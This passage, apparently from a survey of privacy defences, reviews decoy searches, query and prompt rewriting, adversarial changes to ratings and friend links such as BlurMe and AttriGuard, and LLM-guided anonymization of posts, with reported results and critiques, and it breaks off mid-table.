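The attack was probably easier in this experiment because the real searches dated from 2006 and the decoys came from much later news feeds, so a classifier could partly rely on names and events that were new. A real search engine, however, would have years of history instead of two months. It could also use the timing of searches, which did not help here. Erola Cañellas points out that decoys arriving while the user is normally asleep or away from the computer are easy to recognise.

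### Hiding a word among equally common ones

GooPIR, a program that Domingo-Ferrer, Solanas and Castellà-Roca described in 2009, puts the decoys into the same query as the real term. In Viejo's example, a user who wants to search for "university" sends

number OR university OR better OR man.

The program then reorders the results on the user's computer so that the pages about universities come first. It chooses decoys that are about as common as the real word, and all four words here have frequencies between 0.0062 and 0.0069. If the program had hidden "dialysis" among "number", "better" and "man", the search engine could easily have picked out the real word.

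With three decoys, a search engine that used only word frequency would have a 25% chance of guessing the real term. It can improve its odds by also using meaning, because people search for "university" far more often than for "better", even though both words are common in ordinary text. Several searches on one subject make the guess easier still. If the user then searches for "scholarship" and "dormitory", each with three decoys, there are 64 ways to choose one word from each query, and probably only one of them forms a sensible subject. In a later test, an attack that compared queries with a profile of the user's earlier searches identified at least half of the real queries that GooPIR had hidden.

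GooPIR also handles only single words, because random words do not combine into believable phrases. In the AOL data, about 60% of searches contained more than one word.

### Decoys at a chosen distance

Random decoys make a user's interest profile less accurate, so the search engine can no longer use it to improve the results. In 2012, Viejo and three colleagues tried to avoid this by letting users choose how far the decoys are from their real interests. Their program finds the search term in the Open Directory Project, the tree of subjects that Viejo also uses to classify posts, and moves a set distance through the tree to find a decoy.

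For example, "carrots" is in a category under Cooking, Soups and Stews, Fruit and Vegetable. Going up one level and down again leads to "tomatoes", so the program could add a search for "tomato". The search engine's profile would still show that the user likes to cook, but not which vegetable they had in mind. Moving farther through the categories might lead to a decoy about baking or even cars, which would hide more and make the profile less useful.

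A short distance between the real query and the decoy is not enough for sensitive subjects. If someone searches for one sexually transmitted disease and the program adds a search for another, the search engine can still reasonably infer that the user is worried about such diseases. The user would need decoys from a different branch of the tree, which would distort the profile the scheme is meant to preserve.

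A later version can handle longer searches. It extracts the noun phrases and treats the most informative one, meaning the one that occurs least often, as the user's main interest. In a search for "Tom Cruise films set in Europe", the program would choose decoys similar to "Tom Cruise", because that phrase is rarer than "Europe". This rule can fail when the sensitive word is common. In a search for "Tom Cruise diet for diabetes", the program might base its decoys on "Tom Cruise" instead of "diabetes".

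### Decoys based on the user's own posts

*Providing useful and private Web search by means of social network profiling* (Viejo and Sánchez, 2013) uses a person's posts to choose the topics of decoy queries. Earlier schemes learned the user's interests from past searches, which can be misleading. Viejo and Sánchez also published a journal article on the idea, *Profiling social networks to provide useful and privacy-preserving web search* (2014).

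The program keeps two interest profiles on the user's computer. The local profile shows what the user posts about on a social network such as Twitter. The public profile is the program's estimate of what the search engine has learned from the user's searches, including the decoys. After each real search, the program follows these steps:

1. Classify the search and add it to the public profile.
2. Subtract each category's share of the public profile from its share of the local profile.
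3. Choose the category with the largest gap, send a decoy from it and add the decoy to the public profile.

In Viejo's worked example, the user's posts are 75% about science and 25% about business. The user's first search is for the footballer Leo Messi.

| Category | Local profile | Public profile after "Leo Messi" | Gap (percentage points) | Public profile after the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
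| Science | 75% | 0% | +75 | 50% |
| Business | 25% | 0% | +25 | 0% |
| Arts | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Sports | 0% | 100% | −100 | 50% |

Science has the largest gap, so the program searches for "climate change". The search engine has now received one search about sport and one about science. If the program sent two more decoys, one about business and one about science, the public profile would be 50% science, 25% business and 25% sport, which is fairly close to the mix of topics in the user's posts.

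Viejo and Sánchez want to reveal the user's broad interests to the search engine but hide the specific ones. If the user's profile shows an interest in science, the search engine can infer that "Mercury" probably means the planet or the element, not the singer Freddie Mercury. But if the user's real interest is a particular gene therapy, decoy queries about climate change and other sciences make that interest harder to single out. According to the 2013 abstract, posts allow better personalisation than past searches do, with an equivalent level of privacy.

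However, the rule for choosing decoys has a serious weakness. The user in the example never posts about sport, so Sports can never have the largest gap, and the program will never send a decoy about it. A search engine operator that knew about the program and found the user's posts could therefore conclude that every search about sport was real. This hardly matters for football, but people often search for subjects they would not post about, such as an embarrassing illness. If this user searched for "HIV test", the program would add decoys about science and business, leaving the HIV search as the only one about health.

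The program also corrects the profile less evenly than the example suggests. If the user kept searching for football and the program added one decoy each time, Science would always have the largest gap, so the public profile would stay at about half sport and half science, with no business.

### More decoys, not always more privacy

Sending more decoys may do little to improve these schemes if the search engine can recognise them. Peddinti and Saxena replayed one user's searches with TrackMeNot set to five different speeds, the fastest being 10 decoys a minute. Their best classifier found 56.25% of the real searches at every speed. The extra decoys resembled the earlier ones, so they were just as easy to filter out.

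Balsa, Troncoso and Díaz (2012), in *OB-PWS*, analysed six schemes that add decoy searches and found vulnerabilities in their designs. *OB-WSPES* tested five schemes against ten attacks and found that using more decoys does not necessarily increase privacy. The effect depends on how closely the decoys resemble the user's real searches and on what the attacker already knows.

A search engine can also store the searches and attack them later. Houssiau and colleagues point out in *Web Privacy* (2023) that once somebody breaks a scheme, all the past searches it was supposed to hide are open to attack. Updating the program protects only future searches. Decoys from 2010 that could fool the classifiers of the time might not fool a current language model.

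### Sending searches through friends

Searches by real people are more convincing decoys than those a simple program writes. In 2010 Viejo and Castellà-Roca proposed that friends on a social network should submit searches for each other. A user's computer either sends a search directly to the search engine or passes it to a friend's computer, which makes the same choice. The results return along the same path. The search engine therefore receives a mixture of the user's own searches and other people's from each account.

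Because friends often share interests, the mixed profile may still be good enough for personalised results. Viejo notes that the 2010 paper did not prove this.

Erola Cañellas improved the way the program chooses who submits a search. It is more likely to choose friends who have many friends themselves, since they can spread the searches more widely. In the basic version, the probability of choosing friend *j* is

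*P*(*j*) = *Hⱼ* / (*H*₁ + … + *Hₖ* + 1),

where *Hⱼ* is the number of friends that friend *j* has and *k* is the number of friends the user has. If a user has three friends, who have 2, 3 and 4 friends of their own, their probabilities are 20%, 30% and 40%. The user submits the remaining 10% of searches directly. The full version varies these probabilities at random so that the search engine cannot work out who is at the centre of the group.

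The program also discourages people from sending searches to their friends without accepting any in return. Each user starts by accepting all their friends' searches. Every time a user accepts a search from a friend, the probability of accepting that friend's next one falls by three percentage points. It rises by six points whenever the friend accepts a search from the user. A friend who never accepted any would be cut off after the user had accepted 34 of theirs.

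Erola Cañellas simulated a network of 1,000 users, using real searches from the AOL data. Exposure was the share of the entropy in a user's real searches that an observer could remove by seeing what the user's account had submitted. It was 10% or less for 81% of users. About 41 users had an exposure above 60%, and 28 of them had only one or two friends.

These figures probably overstate the protection, because the measure treats every search as a separate symbol. If a user makes ten searches about dialysis and their account submits one of them, the measure counts the other nine as hidden, although that one search already reveals the user's interest in dialysis to the search engine.

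The detour also takes time. Erola Cañellas estimates the delay as

2 × number of friends on the path × 0.53 seconds + 0.4 seconds.

That gives about 1.5 seconds with one friend and 3.6 seconds with three. The formula may overestimate the delay, because the thesis describes 0.53 seconds as the round-trip time and then doubles it. In an earlier scheme, three strangers shuffled their encrypted searches before submitting them, which took 5.2 seconds (3.2 in a later version). A direct search takes about 0.3 seconds.

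Viejo warns that the friends scheme is weak against the predecessor attack, in which the attacker takes part in the network, perhaps with several accounts, and records who passes on each search. A friend who hands over a search about a rare illness may only be forwarding it, so one search is weak evidence. But if the attacker receives 100 searches about that illness over several months, 40 from one person and 60 from a dozen others, that one person is probably the author. This is because the author is at the start of every path, while the people who forward the searches can vary. The attack works only if the attacker can tell that the searches belong together, which is easy when the subject is unusual.

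Even without an attack, the friends who forward a search can read it. Many people would rather let a company see a search about their marriage than let someone they know see it. They may also be reluctant to submit their friends' searches, since a search engine or the police could hold them responsible for a search they did not write.

### Splitting a search and rebuilding the results

Adding decoys still sends the real search to the search engine unchanged, while query rewriting tries to avoid sending it at all. *Anonymising Queries by Semantic Decomposition* (Bollegala, Machide and Kawarabayashi, 2019) replaces a search term with several related words, adds some unrelated ones and rebuilds the results on the user's computer.

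The method compares the meanings of words by their embeddings and works in four steps:

1. Take the embedding of the real term, add random noise to it and find the words with the closest embeddings. These are the related words.
2. Choose some distractors, which are words with a different meaning that also resemble each other. Random words would be too easy to filter out.
3. Send all the words to the search engine as separate searches, in random order.
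4. Discard the results for the distractors and combine the rest.

For the search "Hitler", the related words were "nazi", "führer", "wehrmacht", "gun", "guns", "nra", "pistol" and "bullets". The distractors were mostly American place names, such as "schenectady" and "tallahassee".

Bollegala and colleagues measure the privacy of a search by its anonymity, *α*, which is how little the search words resemble the real term on average. Reconstructability, *ρ*, is the share of the documents containing the real term that the user recovers. The "Hitler" search had an anonymity of 0.87 and a reconstructability of 0.83.

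The two goals conflict. With a single related word, reconstructability is simply the probability that a document containing the real term also contains the related one. Under a standard model of how embeddings reflect the words that occur together, this gives roughly

log *ρ* = *a* + *b*(1 − *α*),

where *a* and *b* are constants for a given search and *b* is positive. Words that reveal less about the search therefore also recover fewer of its results.

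To test the protection, Bollegala and colleagues simulated a search engine that sorts the words into groups by meaning, chooses the most coherent group and guesses that the word closest to the group's centre is the real search term. Without distractors, this attack found the real term 19% of the time even at the highest level of noise. Adding 20 distractors made it much less successful. When the real term was "Hitler", the guesses included "albany", "smith" and "rifle".

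But a search engine that received "nazi", "führer" and "wehrmacht" in a row could tell roughly what the user was looking for without the exact word. The anonymity score hides this because it averages over all the words. Suppose eight related words have a similarity of 0.6 to the real term, which gives an anonymity of 0.4. Adding 12 town names with a similarity of 0 raises it to 0.76, although the eight revealing words are still there. Human volunteers guessed the real terms more often after the researchers had removed the distractors, and a search engine that could recognise the town names as decoys would have the same advantage.

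Reconstructability also does not measure how many irrelevant documents a search returns. Searching for "guns" and "bullets" returns a huge number of pages that do not mention Hitler. The tests used mainly single-word searches of Wikipedia and a simple search engine that returned every matching page in no particular order. Anyone using the method on the web would have to find the useful pages among millions, perhaps with a program on their own computer that ranked them.

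### Swapping risky searches for safer ones

Incognito, a program by Masood and colleagues, takes a simpler approach to rewriting. It estimates how risky each search is and replaces the riskiest ones with similar searches that other people have made. It can do the same with other short texts, such as app reviews.

A search has a higher risk score if few other people make similar sequences of searches, if the user has made it often before, and if the user's history includes names or places that could identify them. Incognito estimates the probabilities behind this score from past searches and replaces any search with a risk above 75%. It measures the loss of utility as 1 minus the similarity in meaning between the original search and its replacement. The table shows some of the replacements, with two spellings corrected.

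| Original search | Replacement | Risk before | Risk after | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best clinic for prostate cancer | best clinic for prostate cancer research | 98.9% | 50% | 0.09 |
| can you take tylenol while pregnant | can you take medicine while pregnant | 98.1% | 0% | 0.36 |
| stomach cancer signs | testicular cancer | 97.8% | 0% | 0.41 |
| how to deal with an alcoholic | Christianity and the alcoholic | 83.3% | 50% | 0.45 |
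| inoperable bladder cancer | bladder sonogram | 98.4% | 0% | 0.65 |

The replacement for the Tylenol search would probably still lead to a useful answer, but someone worried about stomach cancer learns nothing from pages about testicular cancer. The median loss of utility for the AOL searches was around 0.6, higher than for most of the examples in the table.

The risk scores are also a doubtful measure of privacy, because they come from Incognito's own model rather than from an attack on the altered searches. The model assigns no risk to a search for "testicular cancer", yet the search still suggests that the user is worried about cancer and could lead a profiler to record the wrong disease.

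Masood and colleagues consider an adaptive attacker who has the same model and training data. If a user's risk score climbs with every search and then drops to zero, the attacker can guess that Incognito replaced the last search and look for riskier ones that would fit. To make these drops harder to interpret, they add random noise to the model's counts, but this can also lead to worse replacements. For app reviews, noise raised the median loss of utility from 0.64 to 0.90.

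### Rewriting prompts for chatbots

People now ask chatbots many questions they would once have typed into a search engine, and they usually include more detail. Much of that detail isn't needed for the answer, so a prompt is easier to rewrite than a search for "stomach cancer signs".

*PAPILLON* (2025) presents a system that combines a small language model on the user's computer with a more capable one run by a company. The small model rewrites the user's request as a new prompt without the personal details. The company's model answers this prompt, and the small model then uses the answer and the original request to write a reply.

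Suppose a user wants a letter asking their landlord, Mr Hale of 12 Mill Lane, to wait for the rent because they have just started dialysis. The small model could send the company a request for a polite letter from a tenant who, for medical reasons, needs more time to pay. It would then add the name, the address and, if necessary, the dialysis to the letter it gets back. The company would still learn that someone is ill and short of money, but not which illness they have or where they live.

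In tests on real requests from public collections of chatbot conversations, the best version of PAPILLON kept answer quality high for 85.5% of requests, while 7.5% of the personal information leaked. PAPILLON can restore the missing details afterwards, whereas with the search schemes, disguising the question mostly makes the answer less useful.

The leakage figure covers only personal details that appear in the request, not what a profiler could infer from the rest. Staab and colleagues found that a language model can work out someone's city from a remark about traffic. The rewriting model would have to detect such clues too, and a small model is likely to miss some that a larger one would use. If the user is logged in, the company can also combine the rewritten prompts into a profile, much as AOL's log combined Thelma Arnold's searches.

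Some details are essential to the question. Someone who asks what to eat during dialysis has to mention dialysis, because a prompt about "a medical condition" would get a useless answer. The user can ask the small model alone, which keeps the question on their own computer, but the answer may be less reliable.

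## Changing likes, ratings and friend links to mislead a classifier

Likes, ratings and friend links are easier to disguise than posts or searches, because most classifiers treat each one as a number. A program can calculate which changes would affect a prediction most, and a few of those can shift it more than a hundred random changes.

Suppose a logistic regression adds up a weight for every page a user likes and predicts "man" if the total is above zero. It gives a user with a total of 3 a 95% chance of being a man. If the typical page has a weight of about 0.1, positive or negative, 100 random likes would move the total by only about 1, in either direction. Four likes for pages with a weight of −1 would lower the total from 3 to −1 and the estimated chance to 27%.

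An input altered like this to fool a classifier is called an adversarial example. Researchers usually study adversarial examples as a weakness that attackers exploit, but Jia and Gong (2019) argue in *Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* that users can exploit it against profilers.

People are bad at finding these changes by themselves. In *Human intuition as a defense against attribute inference*, Waniek, Suri and colleagues (2023) tested 1,168 people recruited online. In one task, participants saw a Yelp review, learned the reviewer's gender and tried to hide it by replacing three of eight words with synonyms. Four of the words were the most typical of that gender and four the least. The participants' choices protected the reviewer about as well as random ones, while an algorithm did far better. The result was similar when participants chose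 which photos to remove from a set to hide the country where the photos were taken.

### BlurMe and its successors

Weinsberg and colleagues designed BlurMe to hide users' gender from classifiers that infer it from film ratings. BlurMe trains a logistic regression on users whose gender is known, then ranks films by how strongly they indicate that a user is male or female. If a man has rated 100 films, BlurMe might add ratings for 10 more that strongly indicate a woman. BlurMe can give each added film its average score, so that the film's overall rating hardly changes.

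Strucks and colleagues list the original results for three ways of choosing films from the list. Without BlurMe, the classifier's accuracy was 80.2%.

| Choice of films | 1% extra ratings | 5% extra | 10% extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 77.6% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| At random, favouring high weights | 75.2% | 58.6% | 35.5% |
| Highest weights first | 57.7% | 17.3% | 2.5% |

The lowest figure is not a success, because an attacker who knows that everyone in the data uses BlurMe can reverse the classifier's answers and be right 97.5% of the time.

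BlurMe is also easy to detect because it keeps adding ratings for the same few films, so their rating counts rise sharply. *Persuasion* ended up with about ten times its original number of ratings. Strucks and colleagues' version, BlurM(or)e, stops adding ratings for a film once its count has doubled, and removes some ratings from users who have rated at least 200 films. With 10% extra ratings, the classifier's accuracy was 19%, so reversing its answers would still give the right result 81% of the time.

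Strucks and colleagues also tested the classifier with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With 10% extra ratings, its accuracy was then 70% instead of 2%, which shows that the near-total collapse in the original test depended on how the attacker had prepared the data. The 70% does not prove that the classifier could still detect gender, because always guessing "man" would have been right for 72% of users.

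Later researchers tried to make the added films less conspicuous and more to the user's taste. Slokom, Hanjalic and Larson (2021), in *Towards user-oriented privacy for recommender system data*, point out that a man may not want *Gone with the Wind* in his profile. Their program, PerBlur, chooses which films to add from the 50 most typical of the other gender, picking those that people with similar tastes have rated. It can also remove the films most typical of the user's own gender.

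Slokom and colleagues aimed for an AUC of 0.5, at which a classifier does no better than chance and reversing its answers doesn't help. On the MovieLens film ratings, the AUC was 0.87 without a defence. It fell to 0.59 with 5% extra ratings, and to 0.53 when PerBlur added only 2% but also removed films. Adding 5% hardly affected the quality of recommendations. BlurMe, which also added 5%, reduced a standard quality score by about 9% for women and 5% for men, so a defence may worsen recommendations more for some groups than for others.

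All three programs need to know the user's gender to hide it. Jia and Gong regard this as a serious weakness, since anyone who broke into the program would learn the attribute directly. Many people would also hesitate to tell a privacy tool about their sexual orientation or an illness.

### When many users hide at once

BlurMe and PerBlur were tested against classifiers trained on unaltered profiles. Such tests become less realistic as more people use a defence, because an attacker who collects new training data will collect altered profiles too.

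*On the Effectiveness of Obfuscation Techniques in Online Social Networks* (Chen, Boreli and colleagues, 2014) studied how users can mislead a classifier, using 1.9 million public Facebook profiles. The defence ranks films, music and other interests by a chi-squared score, which measures how unevenly an item is spread between groups such as men and women. It then adds items typical of the other group. The ranking does not depend on which classifier the attacker uses. When one user changed half of their items, gender inference for that user was 45% accurate. When more users did this and the attacker retrained on the new data, accuracy for these users was 75% if they made up 10% of all users and 85% if they made up 20%.

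The reason is that adding items changes what they indicate about a user's gender. Suppose a network has 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and 50 of the men and 300 of the women list a certain film. Someone who lists it has an 86% chance of being a woman. If another 500 men add the film to hide their gender, 550 men and 300 women list it, and it now suggests a man. In the Facebook data, the ten items most useful for hiding that a user was a man were all listed mainly by women at first, but mainly by men once 10% of users were using the defence.

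When some users altered their profiles to protect themselves, users who did nothing became harder to classify, because the altered profiles made the attacker's training data less reliable.

Choosing the items at random did not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues had more success recalculating the ranking from the latest profiles. If earlier users had all followed the old list, a newcomer with an updated list was well protected, but the earlier users were not. When everyone used updated lists and the defence spread gradually, the classifier's accuracy still rose until about 20% of users had adopted it and then levelled off. An attacker could also install the program and find out which items it recommends.

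### Hiding two attributes

Changes that hide one attribute can also make another harder to infer. Chen and colleagues found that the accuracy of gender inference fell from 87% to 30%, a factor of almost three, when all users changed half of their items to hide their gender. Changes meant to hide relationship status reduced the accuracy of gender inference by a factor of only 1.3. Changes meant to hide whether users were interested in men or women hid gender about as well as changes aimed at gender itself, because the two attributes were strongly correlated.

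Hiding two correlated attributes together, such as gender and orientation, is harder for people with an unusual combination. A straight man can add films typical of straight women, of which there are plenty. A gay man would need films that suggest a woman interested in women, and the data contained only a few weak ones. A lesbian would need items that suggest a man interested in men, and there were none. So the people with most reason to hide their orientation may have the fewest useful items to add. The study is inconsistent about how well its method hid gender and orientation together, so the overall size of this problem is unclear.

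Chen and colleagues also asked people which films they would be willing to add, and received 158 usable responses. Respondents preferred popular, highly rated films. Of the 65 who commented on the idea in general, 12 would accept only items they liked or that fitted their public image. Limiting the choice to 69 popular and well-reviewed films made the defence only slightly less effective.

### AttriGuard, phase I: finding the smallest change

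AttriGuard, which Jia and Gong published in 2018, does not need the user's true value for the attribute it hides. It is designed to run on the user's device, for example as a browser extension. Because the attacker's classifier is also unknown, AttriGuard trains a substitute classifier on data from users who disclose the attribute.

In phase I, AttriGuard considers every possible value of the attribute in turn. For each value *i*, it looks for the smallest set of changes **r**ᵢ that makes the stand-in predict that value:

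minimise the number of changed entries in **r**ᵢ, subject to *C*(**x** + **r**ᵢ) = *i*,

where **x** is the user's row of ratings and *C* is the stand-in. If the attribute is a home city with 25 possible values, the result is 25 sets of changes. The set for the city that the stand-in already predicts is empty.

Checking every combination of changes would take too long, so AttriGuard makes one change at a time. It scales the ratings from 0 (not rated) to 1 (five stars) and calculates how much each possible change would raise the stand-in's score for the desired value. Suppose the desired city is Boston. An app the user hasn't rated has a weight of +2 for Boston, so a five-star rating would raise the score by 2. Another app, that the user gave five stars, has a weight of −3, so removing that rating would raise the score by 3. AttriGuard removes that rating first, then repeats the calculation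 and makes further changes until the stand-in predicts Boston. This finds a small set of changes, but not always the smallest.

Users can choose whether AttriGuard may change existing ratings, add new ones or do both. If changing or adding ratings alone cannot produce the desired prediction, AttriGuard does both.

### AttriGuard, phase II: choosing at random

In phase II, AttriGuard draws one city at random for each user and makes the changes that lead the stand-in to predict it. Jia and Gong explain that making the stand-in predict the same city for everybody would take too many changes for some users.

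The probabilities of this draw, **q**, should be as close as possible to a target distribution, **p**. The target might give every city the same probability, or match the base rates. The user also sets a budget β, which is the largest number of changes the program may make on average. If value *i* needs *nᵢ* changes, the problem is to

minimise Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*), subject to Σ *qᵢnᵢ* ≤ β and Σ *qᵢ* = 1.

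The quantity to minimise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of **p** from **q**. If the budget is large enough, the solution is simply **q** = **p**. Otherwise, the program uses the whole budget, and the standard method of Lagrange multipliers gives

−*pᵢ*/*qᵢ* + μ*nᵢ* + λ = 0, and so *qᵢ* = *pᵢ*/(μ*nᵢ* + λ).

Multiplying the first equation by *qᵢ* and summing over all values gives μβ + λ = 1. That leaves one unknown, which a computer can find quickly. The formula gives a lower probability to values that need more changes.

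For example, suppose an attribute has two values, each with a target probability of 50%. Keeping the stand-in's current prediction requires no changes to the profile, while switching it to the other value requires 8. With a budget of 2 changes on average, AttriGuard can make the switch 25% of the time, because 0.25 × 8 = 2. The other 75% of the time, it leaves the profile alone, and the attacker's prediction probably stays the same. A budget of 4 would let it reach the 50% target.

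Suppose three target values are equally likely and need 0, 2 and 8 changes. A budget of 2 changes gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the average number of changes is 2/3 + 8/6 = 2.

### How well AttriGuard worked

Jia and Gong tested AttriGuard on the 25-city task described earlier, with 16,238 people who had each rated at least 10 of 10,000 popular apps. The attacker's classifier and AttriGuard's stand-in for it both trained on 90% of the users, and the defence protected the other 10%.

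Changing an average of at most four ratings per user cut the accuracy of several attacks by 75%, to about 10%, which an attacker would get by always guessing the most common city. Four changes are a sizeable number relative to the 23 apps that the average user had rated.

Matching the base rates worked better than giving every city the same probability. The stand-in's first prediction is often right, so an unchanged profile often reveals the true city. If 1% of people live in a user's city, and the prediction is right and the budget allows, matching the base rates would leave that user's profile unchanged 1% of the time, compared with 4% if 25 cities were equally likely.

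The defence relies on transfer: changes designed to fool one classifier often fool another, because both learn much the same links between apps and cities. In the main test, the defender designed the changes using a logistic regression as a stand-in for the attacker's classifier, and they worked best when the attacker also used logistic regression. Against a neural network, a neural network stand-in gave better protection, but finding the changes took about 270 seconds per user instead of 9. With a budget of four changes, the attacker's accuracy stayed below 15% even when no user appeared in both the attacker's and the defender's training sets.

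AttriGuard needed far fewer changes than the other defences to reach the same level of protection. BlurMe did worse even though the researchers gave it each user's true city. Local differential privacy, which they applied to each rating separately, also did worse. It adds random noise to blank entries as well, and almost all the entries in a user's row are blank. If it gave false ratings to 1% of the apps that a user hadn't rated, it would add about 100 false ratings to the 23 real ones. AttriGuard also did the least damage to app recommendations when the researchers set all the defences to reduce the classifier's accuracy to about 10%.

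### Attackers that adapt

Jia and Gong tried several attackers designed with the defence in mind.

| Attacker | Accuracy without AttriGuard | Effect of AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 39% | Accuracy fell to about 10% with four changes |
| Network trained on profiles altered by AttriGuard | 39% | Almost the same as for the ordinary network |
| Network trained by "defensive distillation", to be harder to fool | 40% | Accuracy slightly higher than for the ordinary network |
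| Majority vote over 100 slightly varied copies of the profile | 38% | Still effective |
| Network trained on ratings with unusual patterns smoothed out | 27% | Accuracy fell the slowest, but still approached 10% |

The network trained on altered profiles is the most relevant comparison with the Facebook study. In that study, men added items typical of women, so those items came to suggest a man. AttriGuard draws the new value without knowing the true one, so its changes should be a less reliable clue to the true value. But it leaves most of a user's real ratings in place, and an attacker who recognised the false ones could make predictions from the rest. Jia and Gong acknowledge that a better method of detecting the changes might succeed. They also expect that more robust classifiers would force users to make more changes.

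AttriGuard also protects only a single release of data. Suppose it made a new random draw every month for the user in the two-value example, with a budget of 2. The attacker would see the original prediction in about three months out of four and could choose the most common prediction. Keeping the first draw would avoid this, but the user's new ratings might gradually reverse its effect.

Escobedo, Moscati and colleagues (2024), in *Making Alice Appear Like Bob*, tested other defences against a neural network trained on altered profiles. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for men and women, so blind guessing scores 50%. Their own defence alters only the profiles of users whose tastes are more typical of their gender than average, and at most 10% of each profile.

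| Defence (MovieLens) | Attacker's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| PerBlur, adding films | 62% |
| PerBlur, removing films | 66% |
| Adding the films most typical of the other gender | 88% |
| The same, but skipping some films at random | 83% |
| Removing films typical of the user's own gender, skipping some at random | 57% |

Adding films typical of the other gender made the attack much more successful. Escobedo and colleagues suggest that the size of the pool they drew the films from may explain this. Chen and colleagues' explanation seems more likely, since films that a program adds to many men's profiles become signs that a profile belongs to a man when the program keeps choosing the same few. PerBlur spreads its additions over more films, which may be why it did no harm here, but it gave almost no protection either.

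Removing films worked best and made recommendations only about 1–2% worse. A missing film is a weaker clue than an unusual one, because most users have not watched most films. However, the attacker in this test was not very strong. The earlier classifier, which used only whether people had rated each film, had an AUC of 0.81. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that means a balanced accuracy of about 73%, well above the 62% here. A better classifier might still infer gender after the removals. The test did not include AttriGuard.

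### Changing friend links

Changing friend links can similarly mislead a profiler that uses friendships. In the earlier example of a friend vote, five of a user's friends named Leeds as their home city, two named London and one named York. The user could make London win by four votes to three with four changes, dropping two friends who named Leeds and adding two who name London.

A graph neural network is harder to fool by hand, because it also uses information from friends of friends. *NetFense* (Hsieh and Li, 2021) describes a program that chooses which links to add or remove. The changes are meant to make a private attribute harder to predict while keeping another attribute predictable for people who need it in the data. For example, they might hide people's politics but still reveal their field of study. The program also limits the number of changes so that the network looks much the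 same as before.

In experiments on three real networks, the changes significantly reduced the graph neural network's confidence in its predictions of the private attribute and largely preserved its predictions of the other attribute. But lower confidence does not always mean a wrong answer. If the graph neural network's confidence in the correct value fell from 95% to 60%, it would still predict that value.

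*A Survey on Privacy in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) explains that NetFense selects candidate links, then changes the network to mislead models that have already been trained. These models do not adapt to the changes, so NetFense may have the same weakness as BlurMe. It also assumes that the private attribute has only two values, so it would not suit an attribute like home city, which usually has more.

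Changing friend links creates social difficulties that changing ratings does not. A friend may notice and resent being dropped, and a new friend usually has to accept the request. NetFense is therefore probably more practical for a service that wants to publish a version of its network than for a single user.

Removing a link may not even hide the friendship. *Target Defense Against Link-Prediction-Based Attacks via Evolutionary Perturbations* (2018) points out that software can often recover a missing link from the links that remain. If two people still have 30 friends in common, they probably know each other. In their experiment, Waniek and colleagues also asked people to hide a relationship from such software by choosing three of eight changes to a small artificial network. Again, the participants did about as well as chance and worse than an algorithm.

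### Removing an attribute inside the service

A service can also try to protect its users by changing how its recommendation system works. These systems often reduce each user's history to a representation, a short row of numbers that describes the user's tastes. Anyone who obtained these numbers could infer the user's gender or age from them, even if the service never asked for either.

One solution is adversarial training, in which two models learn together. The recommender learns to predict what users will like, while a second model, the adversary, learns to infer the attribute from the representations. The recommender then adjusts the representations to minimise

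recommendation error − γ × adversary's error,

where γ sets the importance of privacy. If one of the numbers is much higher for women than for men, the adversary will learn to use it, and the recommender will be under pressure to change it. Training continues until the adversary can do little better than guess, or until further changes would make the recommendations too poor.

Slokom and colleagues describe several systems of this kind. *Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning* (2019) presents a system designed to protect both the representations and the recommendations. According to Slokom and colleagues, its recommendations were slightly less accurate than those of the unprotected system. *RAID* (2025) also builds its defence into the training of the recommender.

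Recommendations can also reveal an attribute. If a system suggests pregnancy books to someone, an onlooker could guess the pregnancy without seeing the representation behind the suggestion. Removing every trace of an attribute from the recommendations would also remove some that the user wants.

A good result against the adversary used in training is not enough to show that the attribute is hidden, because that adversary may have been too simple or may have stopped improving too early. A fairer test would keep the finished representations fixed and train new, stronger classifiers on them. The service also needs to know the attribute for at least some users to train the adversary, so it cannot use this method to hide an attribute it has no data on.

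### What altered data cannot hide

Changing one kind of data, such as app ratings, leaves other kinds, such as friend lists, unchanged. Jia and Gong tested AttriGuard only against attackers who used app ratings. In Gong and Liu's earlier experiments, friendships were more informative than reviews, so an attacker who also had a user's friend list might well infer the user's city despite the altered ratings.

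The most important limit is that the service itself can hold data that reveals these changes. When a browser extension adds ten ratings in a second, the service can record the time of each one. If the user deletes a like, the service may keep a record of it. The service also records which films a user watched and for how long, so it can ignore a five-star rating for a film the user never opened.

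Adversarial training does not stop the service from profiling its users either, because the service still has the original histories and can train another model on them. The defence reduces what a thief could learn from stolen copies of the protected representations, but not from stolen copies of the histories.

These methods are therefore most useful against outsiders who see only the altered data. Jia and Gong give the example of Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that inferred Facebook users' attributes from their page likes. A defence like AttriGuard might have misled the firm's classifier, but only for users who altered their likes before the firm collected them.

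## Rewriting posts so that language models cannot profile their author

Posts are harder to alter than ratings or friend links, because people still have to understand them afterwards. A defence therefore has to find the details that reveal an attribute of the author and reword them without spoiling the rest of the post.

### Why deleting names and places is not enough

*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) discusses a comment whose author finds "this left shark thing" hilarious and remembers walking over to see it live after their final exams. The comment names no place, but "left shark" was a dancer in a shark costume at the half-time show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the author probably lived there. Commercial anonymization tools find nothing to mask in this comment because they mostly look for items such as names, addresses and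 phone numbers.

Removing only some of the clues may achieve nothing. Suppose someone writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. If a tool deletes "25", anyone can still work out the author's age, because the iPhone came out in 2007. By the usual measures, this is still half a success, since the tool removed one of the two clues. Staab and colleagues therefore test a rewritten text by giving it to a strong language model and counting how many attributes the model infers correctly.

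### Adversarial anonymization

Staab and colleagues propose a defence called adversarial anonymization, which uses a language model's skill at profiling to guide the rewriting. It repeats two steps:

1. Profile. A language model reads the current text, guesses each attribute the user wants to hide and explains which clues led to the guess.
2. Rewrite. A second model, or the same one with different instructions, receives the text and the explanation. It rewords those clues and changes as little else as possible.

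The loop ends when the profiler can no longer infer any of the attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds. The rewriter may make details vaguer but should not invent new ones. For instance, it can turn "my husband" into "my partner", but not into "my wife".

The table follows an invented post through two rounds.

| Version | Text | What the profiler infers |
|---|---|---|
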